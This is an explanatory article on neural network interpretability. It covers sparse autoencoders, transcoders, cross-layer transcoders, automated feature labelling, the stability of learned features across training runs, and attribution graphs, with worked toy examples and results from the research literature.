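# Using neural networks to explain other neural networks: tracing influence through layers and back to training data

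## What it means for one neural network to explain another

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. In some newer methods, researchers train one network, the *explainer*, to explain another, the *target model*. An explainer may imitate one of the target model's layers in a form that is easier to read, describe the model's internal state in English, report what a change to its weights has done, or predict which training examples shaped a given behaviour. Like other neural networks, an explainer can produce a fluent account that is false, so all of these methods raise the question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the target model actually computes.

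### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages called layers. It takes in pixel values or codes for pieces of text (*tokens*) and outputs a prediction. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers a layer produces for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Each position in a layer's list of activations is a neuron. "Lower" layers are near the input and "upper" layers are near the output.

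The *gradient* of the output with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly. Training algorithms compute gradients for the weights to decide which way to adjust them, while explanation methods more often compute gradients for the activations.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as a running sum:

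$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is what the attention block added and $m^{(i)}$ is what the MLP block added. The vector at any layer is therefore the original input vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, so researchers can ask what share of it came from a particular block. The formula is slightly simplified, because transformers also rescale the vector before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, handles this by treating the scaling factor as fixed for a given input.

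### Why single neurons are hard to read

Listing what each neuron responds to often fails to explain a network, because one neuron can respond to many concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

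The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model has more concepts to represent than a layer has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as most concepts are absent most of the time. On this view, the right unit of analysis is the *feature*, a direction or learned unit in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

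Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because rotating a set of perfectly separate directions also makes neurons polysemantic (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Some of the apparent mixing also comes from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires for both "lender" and "riverside" may be tracking the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two effects in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found more overlap for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem, with 18 to 36% of their features blending senses.

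Neurons can be more useful for explaining a model than the field came to assume. Arora and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose verbs to agree with their subjects, kept a chosen set of neurons active, and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, as small a set as sparse autoencoder features gave. Measuring inside the MLP block, just after the nonlinear step, instead of at its output, was enough on its own to make the sets about 100 times smaller. The result shows that a few neurons can reproduce a behaviour, but not whether each of them has a meaning that fits in a phrase.

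### Two meanings of influence

An activation influences a single run if the model would have behaved differently had that activation been different. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, changing an input or activation and observing what the model then does. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts in which two people go somewhere and one then gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The experimenters run the same sentence with the two names swapped, copy one component's activation from that run into the original run, and measure how much the answer shifts.

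Influence across training is the effect that a training example has on the model's behaviour. If the example had been left out of the training set, the model's weights would be different, and its behaviour on any input might be too. The direct way to measure this effect is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models.

Both questions are counterfactual, and an experiment could in principle answer either one. An intervention takes one more run of the model, while leaving out a training example means retraining it. But a large model has so many components that even intervening on them one by one takes too much compute, so researchers use approximations in both cases. For training data, the classic approximation is the influence function, which uses gradients and curvature to estimate an example's effect without retraining. Within a run, researchers multiply the change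 in an activation by its gradient, but this estimate can be badly wrong. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006 between the gradient estimates and the effects of real interventions.

A shortcut that takes even less computation is to assume that the most active neurons matter most. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* by switching off most of a 4,096-neuron layer in an image classifier. When they kept the neurons with the largest average gradients, the reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaw pictures, compared with 14% for the full network. When they kept the most active neurons instead, it recognised 21%. With only about 1% of the layer left, the network could still match the full network if the neurons were chosen by gradient, but recognised nothing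 in any class they tried if they were chosen by activity.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$$

At $x = (1, 3)$, the first hidden neuron is 4. The second, $h_2$, would be −1, but relu makes it 0, so the output is 8. When $h_2$ is 0, $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. So $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 6, which add up to the output.

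If $x_1$ doubles, the output should be 4 + 6 = 10 according to this breakdown, but the network gives 7. $h_1$ rises to 5, but $h_2$ also switches on, with a value of 1, and subtracts 3. The breakdown is exact until $x_1$ reaches 1.5. Beyond that point, each additional unit of $x_1$ lowers the output by 4.

Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, as the breakdown predicts. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 8 to −4, a drop of 12, which is twice what the breakdown attributes to $x_2$. At the original input, $x_2$ both feeds $h_1$ and keeps $h_2$ switched off, but the breakdown includes only the effect through $h_1$. An exact account of a network at one point can therefore be a poor guide to larger changes, which are usually what people want explained.

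### From hand-written rules to a trained explainer

Researchers designed explanation methods by hand before they trained any. In 2013, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues introduced contribution propagation in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*. The method starts from a classifier's score and works down to the pixels. A node counts as important if it was important to the nodes above it and those were important to the result. They argued against plain gradients using the function $f = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give 4, and the gradient for each variable is 2 in both cases. The contributions are 6 and −2 in the first case and −2 and 6 in the second, so only the contributions identify which variable produced the positive score.

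Layer-wise relevance propagation followed in 2015. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. One rule that does this gives each lower neuron $i$ a share of the relevance $R_k$ of the neuron $k$ above it, in proportion to what $i$ fed into $k$:

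$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

In the small network above, all 8 units of relevance pass to $h_1$, which splits them 1 to 3 between the inputs, again giving 2 and 6. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that conservation alone does not determine the answer. They show a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that pushed the other way. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gave the choice of rule a stronger justification by deriving it from a Taylor expansion (a local linear approximation) of each neuron's function.

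*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) constructed two networks that compute the same function and showed that relevance propagation explains them differently. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight backward methods, including relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, and found that for all but one, the explanations did not depend on the weights of the later layers. A heatmap that ignores those layers cannot faithfully explain the network's decision, however sensible it looks. Researchers have nevertheless returned to relevance propagation for language models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced gradients with relevance rules designed for transformers, which raised the correlation with the results of interventions from 0.006 to 0.956.

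By then a group at Oregon State University had tried learning the explanation instead. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, attached a small extra network to one layer of an image classifier and left the classifier itself unchanged. They later called it the Explanation Neural Network, or XNN. It compresses the layer's activation $Z$ into a handful of numbers $E(Z)$, from which a weighted sum has to reproduce the classifier's score $\hat{y}$ for one category. That goal alone has a useless solution, which is to copy $\hat{y}$ and call it the explanation. So the training objective has three terms:

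$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(v^\top E(Z^{(i)}) - \hat{y}^{(i)}\right)^2 \;+\; \beta \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \log(1 + q\,Q_k) \;+\; \eta \cdot P$$

The first term rewards matching the classifier's score over $M$ images. In the second, $Q_k$ is the average squared error in rebuilding the $k$-th of the layer's $S$ activations from the compressed numbers. The logarithm grows slowly, so the XNN can leave activations unrelated to the category poorly reconstructed and rebuild the rest. This limits how many activations are reconstructed, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder limits how many of its own units are active. The last term, $P$, penalises overlap between the learned features. For the European goldfinch, the XNN produced two main features, which people could name from the heatmaps as golden feathers (contributing 63.1 to the score) and a red forehead (15.2).

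*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's retrospective, reports failures as well as successes. The explanations helped people tell similar seagulls apart, raising their accuracy from 56 to 72%. They brought no gain with breast cancer cells, because people learned that task quickly without them. One learned feature marked the red patch on the head of male downy woodpeckers and a different area on females, who have no such patch. Training did not discourage this, because a feature that merged two cues into "one or the other" still satisfied every term of the objective. The group also found that simple heatmaps could raise people's trust in a network while making them worse at predicting its output. The 2017 heatmaps came from Excitation Backprop, one of the hand-written methods that Sixt and colleagues later found to ignore the upper layers.

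### What explainers learn from, and how they can mislead

Current explainers differ mainly in their inputs and training objectives. A transcoder takes the input to a layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output with few active units. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Explainers that read weights can learn from models that researchers have changed in a known way. Explainers that work on training examples learn to predict influence scores computed by a slower method.

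The reasons for using a second network are practical. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, far more than people could inspect. Retraining a model once for every example in its training set is infeasible, but a trained explainer can estimate the examples' influence in a single pass. An explainer can also give its answer as a sentence instead of a list of several thousand numbers.

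The sentence may come more from the explainer than from the target model, though. Suppose an explainer receives an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and outputs "Paris". The target model may have represented Paris at that layer, or the explainer may have recovered only the words "Eiffel Tower" and added the city from its own training. Explainers of this kind usually start as copies of the target model, which tends to work better than starting from another model but also means that the two share most of what they have learned. Barez and colleagues cite work in which standard tests for such explainers could be solved without access to the target model's internals.

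An explainer can also fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose we train one to imitate the small network above, using only positive inputs where $x_2$ is at least twice $x_1$. The second neuron, $h_2$, is off for all of these inputs, so the formula $2x_1 + 2x_2$ fits them with zero error. An explainer that learned this formula would leave out $h_2$, and testing it on more inputs of this kind would not reveal the omission. At (2, 3), which is outside the training range, it would output 10, while the network outputs 7.

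## Replacing a model's layers with a trained copy that is easier to read

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both turn a list of numbers into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and use the longer list to predict an activation. They differ mainly in which activation they predict.

### Rewriting an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicts the same activation that it receives. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

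$$z = \mathrm{relu}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 entries from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

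With that many features, an SAE could copy its input without finding anything meaningful, so the training loss also penalises activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also weakens features that ought to be strongly active, so many newer SAEs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, another replacement for relu, sets a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

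The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. An SAE that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Using more features makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to read. If every feature were active, the reconstruction could be perfect, but the list of active features would be no easier to read than the original activation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured both accuracy and readability on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose. They also had a language model label each feature and tested how well it could tell which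 words activate the feature from the label alone. Doubling the number of active features from 32 to 64 cut the rise in loss from 1.10% to 0.79%, but accuracy on the labels fell from 74.6% to 71.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Imitating a layer's computation

An SAE describes what is in an activation but not how the model produced it. The two-neuron network in the previous section turned the inputs 1 and 3 into the output 8. An SAE trained on the output would receive only the 8. A *transcoder* receives the 1 and the 3 and has to produce the 8. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its error term compares its output $f(x)$ with the output of the model's own MLP block:

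$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda gave transcoders their first thorough test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They wanted to trace computation through MLP blocks in a way that holds for any input. With an SAE on each side of a block, a path between their features still runs through all the block's neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder replaces the block, so the path runs only through the transcoder's features.

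Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder features were also easier to label. On Pythia 160M, accuracy on the labels rose from 74.6 to 85.4%, although the plain transcoder disturbed the model slightly more than the SAE did. They then added a direct linear path from input to output, making a *skip transcoder*:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ can handle the part of the block's computation that is roughly linear, which leaves the features free for the rest. With 32 active features, skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every model they tried:

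| Target model | Label accuracy, SAE | Label accuracy, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Some of this gain comes from moving part of the computation into the term $W_{skip}\,x$. This term is not sparse and has no labels, so whatever passes through it is as hard to read as before. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to later work.

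A transcoder can match a block's output without matching its mechanism, like the imitator that left out $h_2$ in the previous section. One toy example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, is a model that uses two neurons to compute the absolute value of a number as $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. Even for this simple model, a transcoder can learn to get the right answers in a different way.

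One way to check imitation layers is to mix them with real ones, since a layer that truly imitates its counterpart should work in its place. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) added transcoders to a base model to make it predict the same tokens as a version with further training in reasoning. Without the transcoders, the two models disagreed about the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. With an average of ten active features, disagreement fell to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% achieved by retraining the MLP blocks themselves. The paper then tested hybrids, with some layers from the adapted model and the rest from the reasoning model. The adapted layers worked better in these hybrids than layers from the baseline methods, but this depended on an extra training term, the "bridging loss". Without it, the internal activations still looked close to the right ones, but the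 hybrids' predictions differed much more from the reasoning model's.

### Features that write to every later layer

A language model often carries the same concept through many layers, strengthening it along the way. If each layer has its own transcoder, each transcoder learns its own version of the concept. When a model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

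Their alternative is the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

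At layer 3, for example, the prediction is the sum of what the features at layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so a CLT with 17 layers needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. All the layers train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

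where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about as much as a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vectors stops the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's strength and enlarging its decoder to compensate.

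Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The smallest CLT had 300,000 features. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

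A harder test is to run the model with the copy in place. In the *replacement model*, the CLT's features replace all the MLP blocks, while the attention blocks stay unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To make the test difficult, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the most predictable tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

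An error of 11.5% can change so many predictions because errors accumulate. In training, the encoder at each layer receives activations from the original model. In the replacement model, errors from earlier layers have altered those activations, so later features receive inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. When Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how features affect one another on a single prompt, they add the missing amounts back in so that the output matches the original model's exactly.

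The same thing happens in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the last two MLP blocks of the image classifier CLIP barely changed its accuracy, but replacing all twelve for every token clearly lowered it. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of a 0.6-billion-parameter network, but only on prompts from the task under study, so the figure is not comparable with the 50%.

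Training a CLT no longer takes a large laboratory. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library that was used to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The paper's CLTs for that model and GPT-2 reached an FVE of about 0.7 to 0.8. Other researchers use pretrained CLTs. In *Believe it or Not*, for example, Singhal and Kumar used the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs for Gemma 3 1B.

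However, letting features write to later layers can make a CLT less faithful. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at the next. A CLT feature that reads A can write both B and C, so no feature for the second step has to be active. That lowers the sparsity penalty while leaving the output correct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The CLT replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which common sparsity penalties favour. In real language models, separate transcoders and CLTs sometimes suggested very different mechanisms for the same behaviour, but this evidence is preliminary and the project took one week. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own example. The CLT reduced the chain of Copenhagen features to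 features at layer 1, which made it easier to read. But it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, so if the original model has that loop, the CLT misrepresents it.

### How features get their names

Training does not label the features it produces. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic way to describe individual neurons, which researchers soon applied to SAE features. A language model reads passages that activate the neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses only the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word. The description's score is based on the correlation between predicted and real activity, a method known as *simulation scoring*.

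SAE features score much better on this test than neurons, but the descriptions of them are still far from complete. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the average simulation score was 0.28 to 0.35 for SAE features and 0.42 to 0.51 for skip transcoder features, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

Simulation takes a lot of computation, so most researchers now use simpler tests. In *detection*, a language model uses a label to predict which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it receives passages with certain words highlighted and predicts whether those words activate the feature. The label accuracies in the table above come from fuzzing.

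A model can also be trained to write the labels. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of examples. They kept the highest-scoring descriptions and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them to produce two models, one that writes descriptions and another that simulates neuron activity. Both take little compute to run. An explainer trained this way learns to write descriptions that score well, so it also inherits any flaws in the score.

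The tests check when the encoder switches a feature on, but not how the feature's decoder direction then affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable. The human labellers also looked at which output tokens each feature promotes and which other features it connects to.

### Features from random networks

Good labels do not necessarily show that an SAE has found what a model learned, because SAEs trained on random networks can get them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled 100 features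 from each SAE. Features from the random networks scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model their fuzzing scores overlapped with those from the trained network. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One possible explanation is that the sparse structure comes from the text. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

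$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and merely different directions. An SAE can recover $z$ from either one. This would fit with earlier experiments on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that individual words are.

The scores also fail to reflect a difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, features respond to a wider range of tokens at later layers, as one would expect if they become more abstract, while in random models they mostly respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. They therefore claim only that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs find what a model has learned, not that SAEs find none of it.

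Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In the "soft-frozen" version, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding single features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject while leaving others intact.

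But the soft-frozen SAEs, which account for much of the close match, are only partly random. Their directions can turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. When the directions could not move at all, the FVE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. These fully frozen SAEs still matched ordinary ones at finding single features for known concepts, so that test looks weak. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

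Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs they tested reached an FVE of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This is stronger evidence than the comparison on real models because the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and they did not test transcoders.

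### Features from different training runs

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a *seed*. If its features were properties of the target model, changing the seed should not change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

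Many of the features that failed to recur had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Larger SAEs overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

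Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether features that do not recur across training runs matter. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs (stable) with those that reappeared in at most 5% (unstable). Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

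Together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, although the individual directions differed. The features were therefore not just noise, and the region seems to belong to the target model, which is a partial defence of SAEs. But the label on any one of those directions describes how that particular SAE divided up the region.

Delisle and Tan (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that many language models produce. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variance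 in the activations, up to 99.9% in the models they studied.

A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the direction is an arrow pointing straight up, one upright feature can match it, but so can two features that lean left and right, because their sideways parts cancel. Different seeds produce different sets of leaning features. Removing one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the removed feature look important. A penalty on feature strength favours the single upright feature, because the leaning ones need a greater total length. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with that kind of penalty more stable than TopK ones.

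Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share among all features was still 44–68%. Their explanation therefore accounts for the instability of the features that seem most important, but not for most of what Paulo and Belrose observed. It also conflicts less with Gerasimov and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the leaning features make up only about 1% of the total. Across all features, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur.

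The dominant direction also distorts the fraction of variance explained (FVE). For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance was along this one direction. They missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which hold most of the content.

### A model of activations without fixed directions

SAEs and transcoders both assume that an activation or a layer's output is a sum of fixed directions. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) dropped this assumption and trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion residual stream activations from Llama models. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from activations, and so learns which activations are realistic. This is useful for *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to an activation to change what a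 model writes. Strong steering often produces garbled text, because it creates activations that the model would never produce without it. When Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activations and had the diffusion model remove it, the text became more fluent for the same strength of effect. The diffusion model's neurons also matched human concepts better than SAE features did. Over 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether an athlete plays baseball, the best single neuron had an average score of 0.87 on Llama 8B, compared with 0.76 for the best SAE feature and 0.82 for the best of Llama's own MLP neurons (0.5 is chance). These results improved steadily with more computation. The comparison with SAEs is uneven, since the diffusion model for Llama 8B had 3.4 billion parameters and the SAE had 1 billion. Researchers can use the diffusion model to check whether an activation is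 realistic and whether it contains a concept they already have examples of, but unlike an SAE, it does not break the activation down into a short list of readable parts that add up to it.

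## Following influence from lower to upper layers with attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. A list of the active features does not show which of them produced the answer. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), extending the method that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used to trace paths through ordinary transcoders.

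### Building the graph

The replacement model often predicts a different next token from the original model, so it cannot explain the original's output directly. Researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the *local replacement model*.

The researchers start by running the original model on the prompt and recording its attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers that rescale the residual stream before each block). An attention block consists of many *heads*. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it assigns to the token positions so far, and the head brings over information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Attention patterns and normalisation factors normally change with the activations, but the researchers freeze both at the recorded values.

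They then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version as a fixed *error term*. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

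The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An output node represents the token's *logit*, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

With attention and normalisation frozen, whatever a feature writes to the residual stream reaches later features only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Its direct effects are therefore linear, so doubling its activation doubles them. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

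$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ adds up all the paths from the source to the target. A path that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a path through an attention head multiplies it by the head's frozen attention weight and by a matrix specific to that head.

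Suppose a source with an activation of 2.0 reaches its target along two paths, with weights of 0.5 and −0.1. The edge is 2.0 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. If the target also receives 0.6 from another feature and −0.3 from an error term, its total input is 1.1, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

### Adding up influence and pruning

Most features also affect the output through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the table of rescaled edges, $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

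$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, an output might receive 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. G receives half its input from F and half from an error term, and F receives all its input from the prompt's tokens. F's influence on the output is 0.75 directly plus 0.25 × 0.5 through G, or 0.875, and the error term's influence is the remaining 0.125. The share of influence that traces back to the tokens, here 0.875, is the graph's *replacement score*. A more lenient measure, *completeness*, gives partial credit when errors supply only some of the input to an important node.

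Because these scores use absolute values, they measure the size of a node's influence on the output but not its direction. If F raises the output directly and lowers it through G, both paths add to F's score.

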